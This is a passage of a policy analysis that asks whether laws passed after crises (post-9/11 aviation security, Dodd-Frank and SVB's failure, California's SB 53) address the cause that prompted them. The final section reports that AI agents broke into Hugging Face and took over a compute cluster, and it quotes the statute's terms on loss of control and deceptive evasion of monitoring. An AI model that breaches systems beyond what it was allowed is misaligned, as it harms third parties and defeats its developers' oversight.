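Replacing the screeners was the act's most visible change, but it mostly missed the cause. A perfectly trained screener would have found the short knives and handed them back, because the guide allowed them. The remedy was a new list of banned items. The FAA supplied one within days by prohibiting knives of any length, and it needed no new law. A better screener might have found out what the two men at Dulles were carrying, but this would have mattered only if the rules prohibited it.

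About 16,200 private screeners worked at American airports before the attack. By the end of 2002, TSA had hired 56,000 people to screen both passengers and bags, and training had risen from about 12 hours to more than 100. It is hard to say whether the federal screeners catch more weapons. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed TSA in 2003, sends undercover staff through checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives but keeps the detailed results secret. In June 2015 ABC News reported, based on a leak, that screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts. Three months later the inspector general, John Roth, described further tests at eight airports, and The Washington Times (2015) quoted him as saying, "We found layers of security simply missing." *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), from the same office, again found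 weaknesses in the screeners' work and equipment.

These tests probably make screening look worse than it is, since the testers know the procedures and face no prison term if they fail. They also don't measure how many attackers the checkpoints deter. But screeners before 2001 often missed even obvious test items, so the undercover tests give little reason to think changing the employer solved the problem.

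A less famous paragraph of the act addresses the plot more directly. It required TSA to make airlines check passenger lists against government information and keep dangerous people off planes. On September 11, the FAA's "no-fly" list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. Two of the men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77, which hit the Pentagon, had been on the State Department's list since late August and flew under their own names. Stopping them would have left three hijackers on that flight, including the pilot, and no one knows whether those three would have gone ahead.

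### Checked bags

Screening checked bags did not address the cause of the September 11 attacks, because none of the weapons used traveled in a checked bag. It addressed an older threat, bombs in the hold, like the one that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 and killed 270 people.

TSA's first deadline gave it 60 days to check every bag, but it had nowhere near enough machines. According to a Senate committee's account, *Senate Report 107-293*, the agency used machines where it had them and elsewhere had airlines match each bag to a passenger on board. Matching stops someone who checks a bomb and stays behind, but not someone willing to die. The airlines had already done this with Mohamed Atta, the plot's leader, holding his bags until he was on the plane.

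By the start of 2003, TSA was screening more than 90% of checked bags electronically. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, estimated how this affected air travel. Airports had started at different times, so the researchers compared passenger numbers at airports that had begun screening bags with those at airports that had not, using a one-in-ten sample of tickets from 1999 to 2003. Connecting passengers provided a good check on the method because they took the same flights as passengers starting their journey but did not have their bags screened again.

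Bag screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6% overall, by 9% at the fifty busiest airports, and by 16% on trips under 500 miles from those airports. The number of connecting passengers did not fall. The lost revenue came to about $1.1 billion for one quarter. Federal passenger screening had almost no effect on passenger numbers.

Some of the people who gave up flying drove instead, which is more dangerous. Blalock and colleagues estimated that this led to 129 deaths in the last quarter of 2002. They multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip, and then by 15 road deaths per million lost boardings, a rate from their earlier work on the months after the attack.

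That number is better read as an estimate for a full quarter of nationwide screening than as a count of people who died in that quarter. The calculation applies the full 6% fall to the whole country for the whole quarter, but more than 150 airports had not begun screening bags by November 19, and some started only in the last days of December. The rate of 15 may also be too high, because it comes from a time when people were afraid to fly and may have driven long distances, while bag screening mainly put people off short trips. Blalock and colleagues called the estimate very rough and could not measure how long the loss of passengers lasted.

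If the deaths caused by bag screening continued for a year, screening would have had to prevent about two bombings on the scale of Lockerbie in that year to save as many lives as were lost. If they continued for three months, preventing the equivalent of half such a bombing would have been enough.

The deadline probably made the delays worse. Most airports sent passengers to a separate area to have their bags screened. By the end of 2003 only seven had built the machines into the conveyor system behind the check-in desk, where screening did not delay passengers. Rebuilding conveyors takes longer than putting a machine in a lobby, and Congress had allowed thirteen months. A later deadline would have delayed protection against a real threat, but the attack had not made that threat more urgent.

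### Cockpit doors and air marshals

The cockpit door rules fit the plot closely. The act required doors that nobody could force open from the cabin, required crews to keep them locked, and prohibited cabin crew from having a key. Using a cabin crew member's key is one way the hijackers may have got in.

Even so, the 9/11 Commission concluded that a stronger door alone would have made little difference, because crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers. When such doors were proposed in early 2001, the head of the pilots' union security committee replied that if there was a noose around a flight attendant's neck, "I'm going to open the door." The doors could have stopped the plot only if crews had also had a different rule to follow. The act's section on training provides one, with instruction in self-defense and in how hijackers think. By the time that training reached every crew,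 they had surely learned from the attacks not to cooperate.

Air marshals are armed officers who travel among the passengers. On September 11 none worked on domestic flights except on the way to an international one. The act told TSA to put them on high-risk flights, with priority for long nonstop flights "such as those targeted on September 11." The hijackers had chosen such flights because they carried more fuel, so the criterion was reasonable, but it was taken directly from the last attack. Armed marshals might well have stopped the hijackers on any plane they were on. Estimates of the share of flights with marshals after the act range from under 5% to 10%. If marshals had been on a random 10% of flights on September 11, the chance that at least one of the four hijacked planes carried them would have been about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and the chance that all four did would have been one in ten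 thousand.

In 2008 Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, worked out the cost of each measure per life saved. They divided its annual cost by the number of deaths it could be expected to prevent:

- Doors: $40 million ÷ (16.67% × 300 deaths) = $800,000 per life
- Marshals: $900 million ÷ (1.67% × 300 deaths) = $180 million per life

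American regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail badly.

The figure of 300 deaths a year comes from assuming that, without new security, an attack like September 11 would happen once a decade. The percentages are also assumptions. Stewart and Mueller assumed that intelligence, airport screening and other measures on the ground would remove half of the risk, and divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew. They then cut the marshals' share to a tenth of its size because marshals are on so few planes. Nobody has measured any of these shares, and resistance by passengers and crew probably accounts for more than a third of the second half. In May 2003, passengers and crew overpowered a man who tried to get into the cockpit of a Qantas flight in Australia.

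The conclusion holds even with large errors in the estimates, however. The doors need to save only four lives a year to cost $10 million per life saved, which they would do even if an attack on the scale of September 11 came once in 125 years. The marshals would need to save 90 lives a year. At their assumed share, that would require 5,400 expected deaths a year, or nearly two September 11s.

A fairer objection is that the calculation counts only deaths and leaves out the attack's enormous economic damage. Including that damage would justify the marshals only if each attack, at one a decade, cost about $510 billion on top of the lives lost, which is more than most estimates for September 11 that leave out the wars that followed. Deterrence might strengthen the case for marshals, but there is no good way to measure it. In a later paper, Stewart and Mueller again found that marshals failed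 the test, as did officers who watch passengers for suspicious behavior, while police work and sniffer dogs passed. This is not independent confirmation, since the same two people used a similar method.

Cockpit doors also have to open during flight, for instance when a pilot needs the toilet. Stewart and Mueller (2013) examined a second barrier that would protect the cockpit while the door is open, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. A crash in Europe in 2015 showed a different danger of a pilot leaving the cockpit.

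### The Germanwings crash

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, who had hidden a serious mental illness from the airline, locked the door and set the plane to descend. The captain called over the intercom, banged on the door and tried to break it down, but it held, as its designers intended. After descending for about ten minutes, the plane crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

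Cabin crew had an emergency code to open the cockpit door if both pilots passed out. A pilot inside could block the code with a switch, because hijackers might otherwise force it out of a flight attendant. This is good design against hijackers, but it also let Lubitz lock out everyone who might have stopped the descent. The 2001 act did not apply to this flight. The plane had this kind of door because the United Nations' aviation body had responded to the September 11 attacks by making similar ones compulsory on larger airliners from November 2003.

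Before September 11, FAA rules required cockpit doors to allow quick entry in an emergency. The new rules gave up this safety feature for security. None of the five questions concerns new harm that a rule may cause, so the new door rule passes all of them.

Congress might have foreseen that a locked cockpit door could keep out the crew when the pilot inside was the threat. In 1999 an EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic, and American investigators later attributed the crash to a co-pilot who was alone at the controls. If the FAA had asked for public comments on the doors, somebody might have raised the danger. But easy entry doesn't guarantee that the crew can prevent a crash, since the EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit and still could not save the plane.

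Before Germanwings, in November 2013, a pilot in Africa locked out a colleague and crashed a Mozambican airliner, killing 33. The two crashes killed 183 people. On Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the doors save about 50 lives a year on American flights alone, or some 600 between the 2003 deadline and Germanwings, which is a clear net gain. If attacks like September 11 would happen only once a century, the doors would have saved only about 60 lives over the same period, and may have led to more deaths worldwide than they prevented in the United States. The doors are probably still worth having, but the size of the benefit depends on how likely another such attack was once passengers knew to fight back.

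American airlines already had a simple fix, sending a flight attendant into the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. Europe's regulator recommended this three days after the crash and relaxed the advice the following year.

### Confidence and other threats

Defenders of the 2001 act can argue that it had two purposes: preventing more hijackings and reassuring people who had stopped flying. Visible security might bring those people back, but the evidence for this is mixed. Blalock and colleagues cite surveys in which travelers accepted some delay in return for feeling safer, and a 2004 poll, published by a union of federal employees, in which 59% of respondents preferred federal to private screeners. In another survey, 63% of travelers said airport security was becoming more of a hassle.

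Their own results show that bag screening drove away more passengers locally than it attracted, and that passengers did not return when federal screeners arrived. This seems to weaken the argument, but it leaves open whether the act as a whole helped, because the study compares airports with one another and would miss any reassurance the act gave travelers everywhere at once. Confidence is also a weak basis for a security rule when the government keeps the results of its own tests secret. In *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), the inspector general's office reported weaknesses in the system's equipment, procedures and staff, and withheld the details.

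The argument about other threats is stronger. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing had shown that a bomb in the hold could destroy an airliner, yet before 2001 airlines left about 95% of bags unscreened. Congress may have used the September 11 hijackings to address this older danger, much as it used thalidomide to pass the effectiveness rule for drugs.

The next plots, however, did not use checked bags. In December 2001 a man on a flight from Paris to Miami tried to light a bomb in his shoe, and passengers and crew stopped him. In 2006 British police arrested a group that planned to carry liquid explosives into the cabin. In October 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent bombs inside printer cartridges by air cargo, and officials found them after a tip. For cargo planes, the 2001 act had required a screening system "as soon as practicable" but set no date. Bag screening did not address the cause of the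 September 11 attacks or the methods used in these later plots, although it may have pushed attackers toward those methods.

TSA's power to make rules quickly did more to keep up with new threats. The agency banned most liquids from cabins within hours of the British arrests, which Congress could not have done. That power also made it easy to add rules and gave nobody much reason to remove them. The surveillance and terrorism insurance laws of the same period had expiry dates, at least in part, but the aviation act did not. TSA made shoe removal a general requirement in 2006 and dropped it only in 2025. An undercover audit has since questioned that change, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that five months later TSA had not yet responded.

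## The Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis

In 2008 mortgage losses ruined several of the largest financial companies in the United States, and the country went into its deepest recession since the 1930s. The main legislative response was the Dodd-Frank Act, named after Senator Chris Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, which President Barack Obama signed on July 21, 2010. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes a count by Romano that put the act at 848 pages, compared with 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley.

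Congress took almost two years to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, far longer than it took to pass the laws of 2001 and 2002. Even so, the commission it had set up in 2009 to explain the crisis did not report until January 2011, six months after the Act was signed.

### The companies that failed in 2008

Most of the companies at the center of the crisis were not legally banks. In 2008, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, already supervised companies that owned banks, which the law calls bank holding companies.

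| Company | Business | What happened in 2008 | Bank holding company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Investment bank | Sold to JPMorgan Chase in March, with the Fed's help | No |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mortgage finance | Government took control on September 7 | No |
| Lehman Brothers | Investment bank | Filed for bankruptcy on September 15 | No |
| AIG | Insurance | Fed lent it $85 billion on September 16 | No |
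| Reserve Primary Fund | Money market fund | Shares fell below $1 on September 16, starting a run on similar funds | No |
| Washington Mutual | Savings bank | Regulators closed it on September 25 | No |
| Wachovia | Bank | Agreed in October to sell itself to Wells Fargo | Yes |

A law that only tightened the rules for bank holding companies would have covered none of these companies except Wachovia. Washington Mutual took deposits like any other bank, but its parent belonged to a separate legal category for owners of savings institutions. AIG got into trouble mainly by selling insurance against losses on mortgage securities, through a unit that no bank regulator supervised closely.

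The Dodd-Frank Act set a size above which bank holding companies automatically faced stricter standards, and it let a council of regulators add other financial companies one by one. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies in September 2008 to get the Fed's support, and they could have escaped the new standards by giving up their banks. To prevent this, the act kept large companies that had taken bailout money under the Fed's supervision even if they gave up their banks. Lawyers nicknamed this the "Hotel California" provision.

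### The size lines

The act required stricter standards for every bank holding company with $50 billion or more in assets. These standards covered capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets a bank can sell quickly), stress tests, and plans for an orderly failure.

Many people, including Frank, came to think the $50 billion threshold was too low. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Congress exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from most of the standards, and let the Fed decide which should apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 tailoring rule sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest treatment to most banks in that middle range.

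Banks react to Dodd-Frank's size thresholds. Until 2018, banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run their own stress tests, among other requirements. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson compared banks just below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds with other banks, before and after the act, and found that those near a threshold slowed their growth. Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the distribution of bank sizes to estimate the cost of crossing a threshold. If crossing is expensive, unusually many banks will sit just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, and the size of the cluster indicates how much profit banks will give up to stay below. They concluded that the costs were substantial but well below what the banks themselves reported.

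New York Community Bank kept its assets a little under $50 billion for years. In 2015 it agreed to a merger that would have taken it well past the $50 billion threshold and spread the new regulatory costs over a much larger business, but the deal fell through. An awkward side effect of the threshold is that the banks that do cross it may be the ones growing fastest. But Congress was worried about very large banks, so a threshold that discourages banks from growing may do some good.

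### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed it that day. In the 2008 run on Wachovia, depositors withdrew about $10 billion over eight days.

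SVB's parent had about $212 billion in assets, far above the old threshold but below the new one. Congress helped create this later gap in coverage by amending a law that would have covered the company in full.

How much the 2018 law contributed to SVB's failure is disputed. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review listed four causes in this order: the bank's managers, supervisors' failure to see how serious the problems were, their slowness in making the bank fix them, and the 2018 law together with the Fed's policies under it. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, favored tougher rules. Even so, the review's chapter on regulation gives enough detail to check its claim about the law, because the Fed worked out how SVB would have fared under the old rules.

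| Old requirement | What would have triggered it | How SVB would have fared |
|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress | $10 billion in foreign exposure | 91% of the required amount in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Counting paper losses on bonds available for sale against capital | $10 billion in foreign exposure | Main capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% |
| Annual stress tests by the Fed | $50 billion in assets | First test in 2020 instead of 2024 |

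The first two requirements applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, independently of the $50 billion line. SVB passed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020, but the Fed had removed that trigger for banks like SVB in 2019. The most useful of the lost rules therefore depended on a threshold that few people outside banking had heard of.

Under the old liquidity rule, SVB would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 until it failed. Those shortfalls would have given a year of warning and are the best evidence against changing the rule. But the shortfall in February 2023 was about $14 billion, roughly a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw in two days, so holding the extra assets would not have stopped the run. The old rule might have helped only by forcing managers or supervisors to act in 2022.

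The old capital rule would have helped less, because SVB's ratio would still have been 10.4%, comfortably above the required 7%. The rule counted losses only on bonds the bank had labeled as available for sale. SVB's larger losses, about $15 billion at the end of 2022, were on bonds it had said it would keep until they matured, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted those losses against capital. The stress tests also had a gap. SVB failed partly because interest rates rose, but in its 2022 test the Fed assumed that they would fall (Congressional Research Service, *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, 2023).

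Slow supervision is a better reason to blame the size thresholds. In 2018 the Fed also raised the size at which a bank moves to its large-bank examiners, from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. In its review, the Fed estimated that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew, partly because of the pandemic. According to Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), the Fed's inspector general blamed the 2018 change only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

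Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Senate that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. Kupiec (2023) argued that anyone could see from the bank's public filings that it was probably insolvent at market prices. This is a good argument that supervisors had the information they needed. It is a weaker defense of the lines, because supervisors still had to act on that information, and acting is easier when a bank has visibly broken a rule.

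In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, announced the first findings of an outside review by a consulting firm. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), the review concluded that the 2018 law did not cause the delays and blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. The Fed has not released the full report, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule, so she has as much of a stake in the answer as Barr did. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, which suggests that they contain little new evidence. They also concern the supervisors' delays and leave open whether weaker requirements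 made the bank more fragile.

The asset thresholds probably explain some of the delay in supervision but little of the run on SVB. The transition periods may have done more damage than the thresholds. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in June 2021, but the stricter standards began to apply only in July 2022, the reduced liquidity rule would have started in late 2023, and the first stress test would have come in 2024. A company that triples in size in two years can fail before the rules fully apply.

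The Fed's comparison also assumes that SVB would have grown the same way under the old rules. The review notes that SVB might have limited its size or its foreign exposure to avoid them. SVB already placed a lot of its clients' money in outside funds, and if it had moved more there to stay under the threshold, the run would have been smaller and the bank safer.

Signature Bank, which New York closed two days after SVB failed, had about $110 billion in assets but no holding company. Congress had written the size threshold for bank holding companies, so most of the stricter standards had never applied to Signature, even under the 2010 wording. Frank had been on its board since 2015. First Republic, which failed that May and was about twice as large, had no holding company either.

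Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks under $250 billion were less likely to endanger the financial system. Within days of SVB's collapse, officials declared the failures of SVB and Signature a systemic risk, mainly because they feared runs on other banks. A bank's size is a poor guide to that danger. SVB was unusually exposed to a run because 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit and most belonged to companies in the same industry.

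The asset thresholds for tougher bank standards may soon rise again. Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Fed plans to raise them. Bowman had suggested in January that the thresholds should follow economic growth. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that this would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion. Some adjustment is reasonable, since a fixed dollar threshold covers banks that are smaller relative to the economy each year. Among the banks that would drop below the large-bank threshold is Flagstar, formerly New York Community Bank. It passed $100 billion in 2023 by buying much of Signature, and needed a rescue by private investors a year later.

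### Adding companies one by one

The Treasury secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists of the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if it finds that the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. This step, usually called designation, requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's.

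All the non-bank companies of 2008 would have been eligible for designation, except perhaps Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which got their own regulator that July. But eligibility would have had no effect unless regulators voted to designate a company while it still looked healthy. The council made its first designations three years after the act. At that pace, it would have had to start in 2005, during the housing boom, to designate Lehman before the company failed.

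The council designated four companies, and none of them remains under the Fed's supervision as a result.

- *AIG* (2013). The council released it in 2017, after it had become much smaller.
- *General Electric's finance arm* (2013). It sold most of its business and the council released it in 2016.
- *Prudential*, an insurer (2013). The council released it in 2018.
- *MetLife*, an insurer (2014). It sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down the designation because the council had considered neither how likely MetLife was to get into trouble nor what designation would cost it. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

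General Electric's case is probably the policy's best result, because the company chose to shrink, which removed the danger. The other cases are harder to judge. AIG fits the facts of 2008 suspiciously well, and the other insurers shared AIG's industry more than they shared the business that ruined it.

People have long argued over whether to regulate companies or activities. One argument for regulating activities is that if the council designates one insurer, its competitors can take over the risky business without the extra rules. Many modest-sized companies can also cause a crisis by doing the same thing at once, as money market funds did. The Reserve fund had about $62 billion in assets, far less than Lehman. The argument for regulating companies is that they are what goes bankrupt, and a swap contract that is harmless at one company can bankrupt another that has too little capital or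 borrows overnight. The council also can only recommend rules on activities to other regulators, some of whom may lack the power to adopt them. For AIG, Congress did both. A separate part of Dodd-Frank regulates swaps, including most of the kind AIG sold, and requires many traders to post collateral as prices move. That rule would have exposed AIG's losses much earlier, and it still applies now that AIG is no longer designated. Drafters of AI laws face a similar choice between regulating companies and regulating activities.

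The council has changed its approach with each administration, although the statute has stayed the same. Its 2019 guidance favored addressing risky activities and left designating individual companies as a last resort. Its 2023 guidance made designation easier, and in March 2026 it proposed returning to the 2019 approach. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, business groups had asked for the 2023 guidance to be withdrawn. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the council would weigh costs and benefits and estimate how likely the company is to fail, much as the MetLife judge had required. A "threat" would have to be capable of severely damaging the wider economy, whereas under the 2023 text it was enough that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy. The council would also write to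 the responsible regulator and request a reply by a set date, but it could not make the regulator act.

Estimating a firm's chance of failure is a sensible way to decide which firms to regulate first, but it would have offered little protection in 2006, when most regulators would have put Lehman Brothers' chance near zero.

### The power to shut a company down

Before 2010, the government could close a failing bank in a weekend. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would take it over, sell what it could and pay insured depositors. No comparable procedure existed for Lehman or AIG, so officials had to choose between ordinary bankruptcy and a bailout. Dodd-Frank's orderly liquidation authority creates a similar procedure, with four steps, for other financial companies.

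1. The Fed's board and the FDIC's board each recommend it by a two-thirds vote. For a securities firm, the SEC replaces the FDIC, and for an insurer, the head of the Treasury's insurance office does.
2. The Treasury secretary consults the president and must then find that the company is in default or in danger of it, that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private rescue is available. A few other findings are also necessary.
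3. If the company's directors object, the Treasury goes to a federal court in Washington under seal. The judge has 24 hours to decide whether it was arbitrary to find that this is a financial company and that it is failing. If the judge does not rule in time, the government wins.
4. The FDIC takes over. It removes the managers responsible, can move the sound parts into a temporary company, and can borrow from the Treasury to keep them running. Shareholders and creditors take the losses. If the company's assets do not repay the loan, the creditors who received extra and then other large financial companies have to.

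The judge cannot review the most important finding, which concerns harm to the financial system. Congress accepted this limit because a review lasting weeks would defeat the purpose.

The authority fits Lehman well on all five questions. Lehman's trading partners canceled huge numbers of contracts as soon as it filed for bankruptcy. The act makes a failed firm's trading partners wait until the end of the next business day, which gives the FDIC time to transfer the contracts. In 2011 FDIC staff estimated that Lehman's ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under the new authority, against roughly 20 cents in the forecasts for the bankruptcy. But the agency was judging its own power, and it assumed that it would have had months to prepare and that a buyer would have come forward. Creditors eventually recovered more from the bankruptcy than forecast.

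Regulators have never used the orderly liquidation authority. When SVB and Signature failed in March 2023, they used an older power, the systemic risk exception in the law on deposit insurance, which lets the FDIC protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. They did so partly because the orderly liquidation authority excludes insured banks, which have their own procedure. It could have been used only on SVB's parent, which had more than 98% of its assets in the bank, and Signature had no parent. Officials also wanted to spare uninsured depositors any loss, whereas the authority is meant to impose losses on creditors. The FDIC later estimated the cost of protecting those depositors at about $16 billion and charged it mostly to large banks.

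The older power needs nearly the same approvals, except for the judge's. The Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury gave them within two days of SVB's closing, which suggests that requiring several agencies to agree need not make an emergency power too slow. But these agencies had closed hundreds of banks and already had examiners inside SVB. An agency with no experience of the company would take longer.

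### The Volcker rule

The Volcker rule bars banks and their affiliates from proprietary trading, which is short-term trading for their own profit, and limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Fed, proposed it, and Obama endorsed it in January 2010, sixteen months after Lehman failed.

The Volcker Rule would have covered even Lehman and AIG, because it applies to any company that owns an insured bank and both owned small savings banks. Its weak point is the fifth question. Washington Mutual and Wachovia lost their money on home loans. Lehman's largest problems were long-term holdings of property and mortgages, and AIG's were the insurance it had sold. The rule restricts none of these. It also exempts trading for customers and issuing new securities. Issuing securities had left Merrill Lynch and Citigroup with many of their worst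 assets. Volcker said in 2010 that proprietary trading had not been central to the crisis.

The rule does prohibit some of the activity that lost money in the crisis. Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion in 2007 on one trading desk's bets on mortgages, which the rule prohibits. Bear Stearns had to lend $1.6 billion to a hedge fund it managed, nine months before its own collapse, and the rule would have prohibited that loan if it had applied to Bear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that the separate proprietary trading desks of the six largest bank holding companies lost about $16 billion in five quarters, mostly during the crisis. The desks made nearly as much in the other thirteen quarters between mid-2006 and 2010. These losses were small beside those on mortgages. The rule therefore misses the cause of the failures but covers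 some of the losses at companies that survived.

The Volcker Rule may still be good policy. Deposit insurance subsidizes a bank's trading because the FDIC bears part of the loss if the bets go wrong, and this would be true even if the 2008 crisis had never happened. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the rule was of little importance to it.

### Bainbridge's critique and the case for the act

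Bainbridge (2011), in *Dodd-Frank*, applied Romano's word "quack" to six of the act's provisions. They give shareholders a regular advisory vote on executives' pay, require independent pay committees, require more disclosure about pay, widen the rules for taking back bonuses, let the SEC allow shareholders to nominate directors on the company's own ballot, and make companies explain whether one person is both chief executive and chair. He considered some of them empty symbolism and others harmful. He argued that such ideas succeed after a crash because public anger moves company law to Washington from Delaware, where it is normally made and where managers and lawyers dominate. This gives unions, shareholder activists and other groups ignored in Delaware a chance to influence it.

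Some evidence from the crisis supports Bainbridge on pay. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared banks' results in 2007 and 2008 with their chief executives' holdings and bonuses. They found that banks did no better, and possibly worse, when their executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Shareholders of a heavily indebted bank gain from risk because creditors and the government share the losses, so giving shareholders more influence over pay is an odd remedy. Another section of the Act, not on Bainbridge's list, told regulators to prohibit pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial companies. That section fits the crisis better, but regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 and completed neither. The Fed found that executives' pay at SVB in 2022 still depended on short-term earnings and included no measure of risk.

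As Bainbridge says, most of the act deals with other things, and his critique does not cover the size thresholds, designation or the liquidation authority, which addressed real gaps. Large banks have also become much safer. The main capital ratio of the largest ones rose from about 5.5% in early 2009 to about 12.5% in 2017, and none of the very largest has failed since, although the government supported markets heavily in 2020 and protected depositors in 2023. Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital, accounts for a good part of the improvement and would probably have taken effect in some form without Dodd-Frank.

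Bainbridge thought the best safeguard would be for Congress to bind itself not to legislate right after a bubble, though he doubted that it would. The legal scholar John Coffee objected that critics like Bainbridge come close to treating democracy as bad for business. Bainbridge also expected such federal rules to accumulate, and Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, whom Blackman quotes, called legislation "a one-way regulatory ratchet." Dodd-Frank's coverage has instead narrowed. Within eight years, Congress had raised the main asset threshold fivefold and exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council had released the last company it had designated. A court struck down the SEC's rule on nominating directors in 2011. The affected banks and insurers had a strong interest in narrowing the definitions and the means to keep pressing for changes long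 after the public had stopped paying attention.

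## California's incident-reporting law, SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report certain accidents to the state. It lost some of its reach while it was still a bill, whereas Dodd-Frank lost much of its reach after it passed, while the companies it covered kept pressing for narrower definitions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the following month a state official told legislators that the break-in had not met the law's reporting threshold.

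No accident prompted SB 53, so the break-in is a scope miss only in a loose sense. But the Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as dangers, and the break-in involved both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. By that standard the miss is serious, because the law required no evidence about the best-documented accident of this kind so far.

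### What a developer has to report

The reporting duty depends on the term "critical safety incident." The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as any of four things:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or altering or copying them, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
2. actual harm from a "catastrophic risk," which the act defines separately;
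3. "loss of control" over a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

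Every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, must report incidents. The 10^26 operations that define such a model include fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and only they can be fined for violations, including failure to report. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

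A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that members of the public can also use. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From January 2027, the office must give the Legislature a yearly summary that names no companies.

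### The break-in under each branch

SB 53 passes the first three of the five questions but fails the one on harm. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, both models involved were probably above the computing threshold, and the law covers models that a company uses only internally.

The weights branch doesn't cover this incident because it requires an injury and nobody was hurt, even if the agents could reach model weights on the OpenAI cluster they took over. This requirement is odd, because if a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would have nothing to report under this branch unless the theft led to an injury.

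The incident does not meet the catastrophe branch of the definition, because rebuilding machines and replacing credentials cost Hugging Face nowhere near $1 billion.

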